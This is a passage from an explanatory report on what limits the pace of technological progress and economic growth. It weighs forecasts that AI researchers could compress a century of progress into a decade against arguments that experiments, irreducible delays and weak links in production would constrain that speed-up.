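# Limits on the pace of technological progress and the rate of civilisational expansion

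## What pace, limit and expansion mean

The pace of technological progress is the speed at which a civilisation gains new capabilities. Its rate of expansion is the speed at which it puts more matter and energy to use, first on its home planet and perhaps later beyond it. Both matter in the long run because modest differences in a growth rate, compounded over a few centuries, can separate a world much like the present one from a civilisation that runs on the energy output of a star. Artificial intelligence has given new importance to an old argument about what limits growth, because machines that could do the work of scientists, engineers and builders might remove some of the obstacles but not others.

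"Technology" has a broad meaning in this literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for all the useful know-how that people can pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, also avoids the word "progress" because more capability does not necessarily make life better. This report keeps "progress" because the word is so common, but uses it to mean only a gain in capability.

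### Ceiling, approach and expansion

People who argue about the future of technology often conflate three questions. The first is whether the laws of physics limit what any technology could achieve. The second is how fast a civilisation approaches any such limit. The third is how fast it expands with the technology it already has.

Technological progress and expansion can proceed at different rates, so an argument that discovery will be fast does not establish that expansion will be fast too. A civilisation that stopped inventing could keep doubling its mines, factories and power stations until it ran short of sites or ore, while one with nearly perfect technology might stay at home and build very little. Bostrom notes that a society that obtains a capability need not use it in any particular way, or at all.

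Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows and that matter to it. The term describes what a civilisation can do and leaves open how large it is. (Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that a civilisation will obtain every important capability that is possible if its development efforts do not effectively cease, is a claim about whether anyone gets there.)

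A long delay in developing a technology is different from a limit on what can be developed. Bostrom asks those who doubt that some technology will ever arrive whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it is near. Suppose that a machine needs a very large number of difficult steps. If each step is feasible, the difficulty causes a delay, but a civilisation should complete the steps given enough time. Difficulty would stop development permanently only if it could not be broken down into feasible steps. This distinction matters a great deal when asking whether technology has a limit, but it may hardly matter to someone planning the next fifty years, who would make the same plans whether the technology will arrive in 10,000 years or never.

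The end state of technological development may be easier to predict than the path to it. Bostrom compares this to knowing where a traveller will be after five hours but not where she will be after one. Someone could be fairly confident about what mature technology would allow and still have almost no idea when it will come.

### Knowing how, building one, building enough

The pace of technology can also mean how soon people learn how to build something, how soon they build the first one, or how soon they build enough to matter. These achievements may be decades apart.

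People can understand how a technology would work well before they can build it. Bostrom describes a method, which the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, that uses established physics and computer simulation to work out how a system nobody can yet make would behave. This method can show that a device is possible, but it does not supply the tools to make it.

The first working example of a technology can cost far more than later copies. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson considered a computer that emulates a particular human brain. He guessed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The first machine would be the scientific milestone, but the economic one would come later, somewhere on the way to the millionth copy.

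Engineers have known how to make solar panels for decades, but solar overtook wind as a source of electricity only in 2025, when it reached 8.7% of world generation, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Building in quantity also adds to knowledge. Hanson argues that most small improvements to any complex product come from the people who build and use it rather than from research laboratories, so a technology that stays at one prototype misses most of the improvement it could have had.

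### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity increases per unit of time. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year doubles every 0.693/*g* years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 2% a year the doubling time is about 35 years, and at 7% it is about ten. The time it takes to get from one level to another is the number of doublings between them (the base-2 logarithm of their ratio) multiplied by the doubling time. Statistical agencies usually report the increase over a whole year, which is larger than the continuous rate. The difference is negligible at 2%, but a quantity that increases by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, while using 30% as *g* in the formula gives 2.3.

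A claim that "growth" will double or triple means little unless it specifies what is growing, because energy demand, total output and output per person grow at different rates. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years world energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold. Energy demand therefore grew about 2.4% a year, doubling every 29 years, and the economy about 3.5% a year, doubling every 20. Output per person has grown more slowly still. Bostrom's figures for the twentieth century, a rise of some 3,700% in total output and 860% in output per person, imply doubling times of roughly 19 and 31 years. Naudé's *Melancholy Hues* (2023) says world output grew about 2% a year over the past century, doubling every 35 years, but this looks too slow for total output and fits output per person better.

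A part can also grow much faster than the whole, though only for a while. Solar generation rose 30% in 2025 and electricity demand rose 3%. If both rates held, solar would supply all the world's electricity in ten or eleven years, and after that it could grow no faster than demand. Hanson thinks fast-growing processes normally slow down in this way, because the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Only very rarely, he says, does one change the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it.

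A quantity's doubling time also need not be constant. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by steady increments rather than by a steady percentage. Under this additive growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The result concerns only productivity, and total output can still grow exponentially if labour and capital do, but it is a reason for caution about any projection that assumes a fixed percentage growth rate.

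### The long-run record

The doubling time of the human economy has fallen greatly over the long run. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the past two million years as three successive economies, each growing at its own roughly steady rate. While people lived by foraging, which Hanson calls hunting, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming, which came to dominate around 5000 BC, shortened the doubling time to about 909 years, and industry shortened it to around 15. Each economy doubled between seven and ten times before the next took over or, for industry, up to the present.

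These figures come from fitting curves to 54 estimates of world output, most of which were inferred from estimates of population. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, could do this because people lived near subsistence for most of history. The foraging figure depends on only two population estimates and the time between them. The population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years, so it doubled between eight and nine times, and dividing the two million years by the number of doublings gives the figure.

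Hanson tried two ways of combining the economies. Adding up exponential curves required four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that matched no obvious way of life. His preferred version combines each older economy *x* with the newer one *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), where a high value of *a* means an abrupt takeover and a value near zero means a very gradual one. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for that of industry. In this version, the industrial transition is still under way, and the observed doubling time of 15 years is still falling towards 6.3 years.

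Hanson then asked what would follow if there were another transition like the earlier ones. His preferred model gave doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he described a doubling time of days and added that the record only weakly suggested this.

The projection is weak evidence because it treats two or three past transitions as a sample from which to predict the next. The same method, applied to timing, gave 1976 and 1996 as dates for a transition that did not happen. The economy has doubled once every 20 years over the past 75 years, which also gives little sign that the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had himself written a heavily mathematical paper on the subject, thought the data so bad that fancy statistics might offer no more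 insight than verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether the long acceleration or the recent slow growth is the better guide. Even with poor data, the record shows that the growth rate is not fixed, since the economy has sped up enormously at least twice.

Hanson suggests that replacing human workers could cause another speed-up. In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he observes that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, but the supply of workers grows slowly and capital is of little use without them. If machines could replace almost all workers, the slow growth of the workforce would no longer hold back the economy. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines do all the mental and physical work of production. An economy in which software does all the office work but people still do the wiring and welding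 is not fully automated.

### Forty-four doublings

How long it would take humanity's energy use to match the Sun's output depends heavily on the doubling time. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. (The Energy Institute's total for 2025, just over 600 exajoules, comes to about 19 terawatts.) The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2 × 10¹³ times as much, so matching it would take roughly 44 doublings.

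| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 909 years (farming, in Hanson's preferred model) | about 40,000 years |
| 30 years (growth of 2.3% a year) | about 1,350 years |
| 15 years (Hanson's figure for industry so far) | about 660 years |
| 1 year | 44 years |
| 1 month | under 4 years |

The starting point hardly affects the result. If present energy use were twice as large, the civilisation would need one fewer doubling. The growth rate matters much more. At 1.7% a year, the rate at which world energy supply grew in 2025, the 1,350 years become about 1,800. Most of the growth comes at the end. Ten doublings before it reaches the Sun's full output, the civilisation would be using about a thousandth of that output, and one doubling before, it would be using half.

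This calculation assumes that the doublings continue and that enough collectors are built around the Sun to catch its light (a Dyson swarm). It gives no reason to expect this, so it is not a forecast. The same curve also could not continue indefinitely beyond the Sun. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, a shorter essay with the same title as the one above, imagines a mature civilisation seen from outside as a sphere that grows at some large fraction of the speed of light. The sphere's volume increases with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about which doubling time a civilisation could attain and how long it could sustain it.

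### The main positions

Views differ on what sets the pace of technological progress. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short piece for the website Edge, calls human brain power arguably the chief limit on the rate of advance, which implies that better minds would raise it. Others hold that no amount of intelligence can remove the time needed for experiments, machines, materials and construction. Hanson thinks the main constraint is the slow supply of workers, and expects growth to jump once factories can produce substitutes for them. Still others point to demand, regulation and political choice, which could hold growth below what engineers can deliver.

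The people Naudé calls Malthusians, after the economist Thomas Malthus, think economic growth must eventually end because the planet is finite, whatever people invent. Those he calls Cornucopians think growth can continue because ideas combine into new ideas almost without limit, and ingenuity will overcome each physical shortage as it arises.

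## The case that intelligence sets the pace

A quantitative argument with three premises now supports Bostrom's suggestion that human brain power is the chief limit on the pace of technological progress. First, research drives technology, so more research effort means faster progress. Second, AI could greatly multiply research effort, because anyone with enough computing power can copy a program, while a new scientist takes decades to raise and train. Third, researchers can use less of the other inputs, such as laboratories, materials and experiments, or expand them quickly. If all three hold, skilled thinking is the scarce input, and abundant AI would produce in years advances that would otherwise take centuries.

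MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out the argument in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They describe a "technology explosion", a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. They think it more likely than not that a century's worth of progress, or far more, would happen within ten years, starting soon after AI systems match the combined research effort of human scientists, whenever that happens.

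### The research growth equation

Economists often write the link between research and technology as

(dA/dt)/A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity. The derivative d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research.

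The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make technology grow ten times as fast. If it is ¾, they make it grow only 5.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances and researchers use up the easier ideas, an effect economists call "fishing out". If β is 3, each doubling of the technology level *A* cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to an eighth.

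Steady progress therefore requires ever more research. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1.25% a year.

When λ is 1, the equation implies that *A* raised to the power β is proportional to all the research ever done. Suppose that β is 3 and that a century of progress means growth of 2% a year for a hundred years, which multiplies technology by about 7.2. Cumulative research must then grow by a factor equal to the cube of that number, to about 380 times the total done so far.

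This figure depends heavily on how much progress counts as a century's worth. At 1.25% a year, technology improves by a factor of only about 3.5 in a century. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the period from 1930 to 2015, assuming λ = 1. With that value, a century of progress at the slower rate requires about 47 times the cumulative research, rather than 380 times.

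The equation has a single term for research effort, so it treats laboratories, materials and waiting time as if they grew along with *R*. It also sets no minimum duration for any process, so with λ = 1, a thousand times as much research would at first compress a year's progress, including drug trials, into less than nine hours. Because *A* is a single number, the equation cannot show which technologies would arrive.

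### How far AI could multiply research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate that this effort would grow 25-fold a year or more once it matches human research effort, if the trends of early 2025 continue. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, which together would let AI companies run 25 times as many copies each year.

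The claim that AI research effort would grow 600 times faster than human research effort comes from dividing 2,400% a year by 4%. Measured by doubling time, the gap is about 80 to one, since AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years. AI would still overtake humans abruptly, because at 25-fold growth a year it would go from a hundredth of human research effort to a hundred times as much in under three years.

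The figure of 25 rests partly on prices. GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI released in late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Price is an indirect measure of research capacity, because even a million copies of a model that can do half of a scientist's job cannot replace a scientist. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count only from parity, the point when AI systems can collectively do almost all the mental work of research. They think parity is fairly likely within the next decade or two, and their argument depends on that forecast as well as on the growth figures.

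They consider two scenarios for the decade after parity.

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

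In the conservative scenario, electricity shortages prevent larger training runs. The aggressive scenario includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next round of improvements. Progress accelerates this way only if each doubling of research input at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance of that.

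Counting copies may also understate how much AI could speed up research. Human scientists differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so a smarter AI could contribute more than many additional copies of an ordinary one. An AI could also work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes or become expert in many fields at once. An earlier version of the argument relied only on the number of AI workers. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper claimed that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold.

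### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. With λ = ¾, making technology grow ten times as fast as usual takes 21.5 times as many researchers. Ideas would also become harder to find at ten times the usual rate, so to sustain that pace, research effort would have to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, research effort would have to increase about 620-fold.

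In practice effort would rise gradually rather than jump at the start, and they find numerically that it would need to double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold. In the conservative scenario it increases ten-million-fold, which they calculate would multiply technology by about 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

These results seem to come from solving the equation in one-year steps. Solving it continuously gives a requirement of about 2,600-fold and a conservative result of about 280 years, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

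The argument is weaker on physical inputs, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise. Research needs equipment and people or machines to carry out experiments, so additional thinking becomes less useful if these do not grow too. To allow for this, they split research effort into cognitive labour, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and capital, with a weight of 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical inputs do not grow, ten million times as much thinking counts as only about 80,000 times as much research effort.

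Repeating the earlier steps with these weights raises the requirement to about 7,400-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario exceeds this by a factor of 1,000. (They put the conservative increase at ten billion-fold at this point in the paper, which does not match the ten million in their own table and makes the margin look like a million.)

However, the split assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though with diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In this model, researchers first do the work that can be split among many people, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that must run in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort makes technology grow 19.6% a year, about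 13 times the usual 1.5%. This looks like enough if we ignore the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, as the model does, but they concede that the case is no longer clear once that tendency is included.

With β = 2.4 restored, the conservative scenario produces between 35 and 40 years of ordinary progress in the decade instead of 300. The aggressive scenario, with its hundred-trillion-fold increase, produces only about 50. Whether AI brings a century of progress in a decade therefore depends less on the number of artificial researchers than on what share of research they can do in parallel.

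### Doing more with the same laboratories

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies to the worry about physical inputs is that the overall pace of technology is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance fast enough to produce a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a fair defence of the average, but it does not help predict when a particular machine will exist. They acknowledge that a field with rapid gains can shrink as a share of the economy, so its gains count for less in overall productivity.

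They also argue that abundant thinking would increase how much is learned from each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could re-examine old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed at first by people working under AI direction and later by robots.

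MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and they estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what it did in one year. But these are predictions, and laboratory work can reveal details important for drug design that AlphaFold does not supply. The example shows that computation can replace a huge amount of one kind of experiment, but it is little evidence about fields that have no comparable program.

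MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that more research effort could take a few years to speed up technology. They think this lag would delay, but not prevent, a century of technological progress in a decade. They also expect an industrial explosion to follow, as automated factories build more automated factories.

### Near-light-speed craft and nanotechnology

Cotra has made a bolder and more specific claim, which the research institute Epoch AI quotes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two after these agents first exist, they will likely have developed technologies such as molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things with molecular precision) or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light.

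In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, a gap she described as 10,000 years of progress. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at everything people can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Within another year or two, she thinks such systems might control enough machines to gather raw materials, run chip factories and so make more of themselves, though she is quite uncertain how hard this would be.

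The growth equation does not easily support this schedule for starships. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, the first two years after parity yield about 8 years of ordinary progress in the conservative scenario and about 30 in the aggressive one. Later in the aggressive scenario, the pace settles at roughly 80 ordinary years per year, or about 160 in two years. If Cotra's year or two begins at that point, her claim requires near-light-speed craft or nanotechnology to be no more than about 160 years away at the present pace. They might be, but the equation does not show whether they are, because it has no term for the difficulty of any particular invention.

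A blog post on the same theme, *The future will be weirder than that*, assumes that 500 more years of ordinary progress would bring nanotechnology and self-replicating probes. It infers that superhuman AI working a hundred times as fast could develop them in about five years. That inference holds only if every part of those 500 years of progress speeds up a hundredfold.

Epoch AI divides Cotra's argument into two steps. It finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts. It is much less sure that a shortage of very capable workers is the main obstacle to technologies such as near-light-speed craft, and notes that hardly anyone has worked out how hard these would be to develop. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate how long development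 would take. No one has yet done this for a near-light-speed craft, so the estimate of "a year or two" is a guess.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the specific bottlenecks critics name might bring growth down from an extreme peak such as 1,000% a year, but do not explain why it should stop at 2%, or even at 10%. In a January 2026 post, she also doubted that physical obstacles, regulation or culture would delay the adoption of capable AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That claim is narrower than the one about spacecraft, since it concerns how soon an industry would use AI systems that already work.

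Unwritten practical knowledge is another possible obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI on those tasks beforehand, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by reading and efficient trial and error. Her second reply assumes that intelligence can greatly reduce the amount of trial and error needed, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can.

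### Growth models outside their data

The values of λ and β come from a period when researchers, instruments and capital grew together, so they may not hold if thinking grows a million times faster than everything else. The economist Samuel Hammond has made a similar criticism of two studies, one by Tom Davidson and one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Hammond thinks that fitting growth models to historical data is often little more than drawing a curve through points, and sees no good reason to expect the returns measured today to persist far outside the range of the data.

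One figure Hammond disputes is the 0.32 return on research that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues. This is the ratio λ/β in the growth equation (1 divided by 3.1), so 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32%. Hammond expects the return to fall towards zero as more AI researchers join, unless there is a major technological breakthrough.

He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps dramatically, and says he could maybe see runaway growth in research findings. His main doubt is whether the findings would turn into economic output at anything like the same rate, and he thinks any burst of growth would be temporary.

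MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion would still hold if this criticism were partly right. If β stays at 2.4, λ could fall from 0.75 to about 0.37 and the conservative scenario would still bring a century of progress in a decade. If λ fell to 0.2, the decade would bring about 40 years of progress. Historical data are of little help in predicting which value would apply, because the world's effective number of researchers grew only about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and their laboratories expanded along with their numbers.

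## The case that experiment and engineering set the pace

On this view, even brilliant artificial researchers might not produce starships within a few years, because thinking produces only hypotheses and designs. Hypotheses have to be tested by experiment, and faster thinking does not speed up the cells, alloys or telescopes involved. Designs have to be turned into machines, and the tools needed to make the parts often do not exist yet. A civilisation with a million times as many thinkers would therefore soon have far more excellent ideas than its laboratories could test or its factories could build.

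### One bottleneck or many

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "intelligence". The narrow one is individual cognitive ability, which IQ tests try to measure, and the broad one is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spaceship to the Moon takes clever people, but also metal, fuel, factories and many suppliers.

Vinding describes two simplified models of growth, at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the one-bottleneck model, individual cognitive ability is by far the main limit on progress, so once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, the economy doubles every few months or weeks. In the many-bottleneck model, cognitive ability is one limit among several, alongside instruments, energy supply and manufacturing equipment. Each generation of tools helps make the next, so technology as a whole has been gradually improving itself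 for centuries. In this model, growth continues roughly on its existing trend when machines surpass human minds.

Vinding finds the many-bottleneck model more plausible, partly because human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years while tools and culture have changed enormously. He also points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He argues that making hardware depends mostly on existing hardware, so better planning or coding would not speed it up much.

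He calls each of these observations weak evidence and relies on their combined weight. The argument about brains shows that growth can rise without better minds, but it does not show that more minds would be useless, because the number of minds also rose enormously. The slowdown is hard to interpret because computers took over calculation and left people to do the rest. If many steps are necessary, automating a few of them would raise growth little, whether or not automating the last few would make it explode.

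### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, an optimist who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the clearest lists of the other bottlenecks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from the economist's idea of marginal returns: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He then imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would limit them.

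Experiments can run only as fast as the processes they study. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years, or decades if they measure long-term health. Many experiments must also run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the one before. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts, and physics sets absolute limits.

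Amodei still thinks AI could give biology 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a handful of methods, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive perhaps more than half of progress in the field, and that biologists make only about one such discovery a year. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than lengthy search. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.

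The CRISPR example is good evidence that biologists sometimes overlook an idea for decades, but Amodei chose his examples from successes, and nobody can count the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. His position is also less extreme than either of Vinding's models. He expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and intelligence to overcome most of those limits over time.

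### Irreducible delay

Amodei notes that a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. The part of a project's duration that more or faster thinking cannot shorten is its irreducible delay. Suppose that this part makes up a share *s* of the present duration, and that AI makes everything else run *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its former time, so

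speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

A ten-year project with two years of unavoidable waiting has an *s* of 0.2. If everything else runs 100 times faster, the other eight years shrink to about a month, so the project takes 25 months and the speed-up is 4.8. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the two years of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

| Irreducible share *s* | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | Upper limit |
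|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When *s* is large, speeding up the thinking saves almost no time. A chain of work that would otherwise take a century can be completed in ten years only if irreducible delay makes up less than a tenth of that century.

The formula describes a single project, but a field can run many slow projects at once. It could therefore make ten times as many discoveries a year even if each one took as long as before. Amodei relies on this when he argues that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. Developing a new kind of machine is harder to speed up this way, because engineers may need one component to work before they can test the next.

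### Weak links

Research can also stall because something necessary is scarce, even when there is no irreducible delay. A weak link is a necessary step that holds back total output when the other steps improve. Unlike an irreducible delay, a weak link may be fixed by spending more money. For example, building more microscopes can end a shortage of them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If some steps of research fit that description, automating the others need not cause explosive growth.

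Whether weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, output can stay finite even when some inputs grow without limit. Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of thinking *T* and experiments *E*, that is, 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*), which has an elasticity of ½. If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and infinite thinking raises it to 2. Doubling the experiments would raise that limit to 4.

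MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for physical inputs gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and everything else 0.3, and assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Ten million times as much thinking therefore counts as 80,000 times as much research effort. With the same weights and an elasticity of ½, it would count as only 3.3 times as much. The case for a century of progress in a decade depends heavily on this elasticity, whose value their main calculation assumes.

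Some evidence about the elasticity's value in research comes from Benjamin Jones (2025), who in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* cites estimates that he and a co-author made for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The elasticity appeared to be below 1 in every field and about ½ in the median field. These estimates come from differences among the people who worked together, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds an example from economics, his own field. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but progress in economics has not sped up by anything like the same factor.

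### How much research AI would have to take over

Benjamin Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research on a fixed budget. He assumes an elasticity of substitution of ½, and that people's work accounts for two-thirds of research spending and equipment, materials and buildings for the other third. If all of those non-human inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of them, because better software does not make a particle accelerator cheaper, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

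The result changes when AI also takes over work that people now do. In the table below, AI is infinitely good at whatever it does. The middle column uses Jones's formula. The right-hand column extends his reasoning to the case where half the spending on equipment, materials and buildings remains as necessary as before.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up, all equipment infinitely productive | Greatest speed-up, half of equipment unimproved |
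|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | no limit | 36 |

The range of tasks that AI can do matters much more here than how well it does them. Jones concludes that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks, however capable it was. If half the equipment stays as it is, AI would have to take over nearly four-fifths. He expects far greater speed-ups in pure mathematics or software than in drug development or particle physics.

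These are initial speed-ups for a given budget, so they don't account for ideas becoming harder to find or for possible increases in research spending. A society that expected great returns could build many more laboratories.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to production in general. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links more severe than in the examples above. Software is about 2% of American output. They calculate that if it became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 1%, or by 2% with an elasticity of ½. They take the mental work that people could do remotely to be a third of the economy. If all of it became infinitely productive, output would rise by 18%, or more than triple with an elasticity of ¾.

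The calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so the programmers whom AI replaces do not take up other work. Benjamin Jones instead lets research money move to the tasks that remain scarce. This is why he gets a speed-up of 2.25 when a third of spending becomes infinitely productive, while Charles Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5 at the same elasticity.

Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades in a model where automated research improves machines, which then automate more research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though an infinite income only means that the model has broken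 down. These numbers come from a preliminary draft. Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give 13% for 2040 in the fast case.

For 75 years in the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same as one where people must always do 3% of tasks. Steady growth today is therefore little evidence for or against a future explosion, which further weakens Vinding's argument from the recent slowdown.

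In an essay with the same title as the talk, Charles Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses the more cautious side of his argument.

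Others expect faster automation than these models assume. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones and Tonetti do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to the weight economists give to weak links. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a recent model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

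*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) replies differently, arguing that automating most tasks can cause a huge one-off rise in output even when bottlenecks are severe. Suppose machines do nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and every worker moves to the remaining tenth. In a simple model where labour was previously the only input, output rises more than 60-fold with an elasticity of 0.45, the low end of the range the paper cites for capital and labour in the United States, and 27-fold with Charles Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

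This reply is strong when more workers or machines can relieve the bottleneck, but weaker when the remaining step is to wait, because reassigning a thousand programmers to a five-year drug trial would not shorten the trial.

### How hard is each technology?

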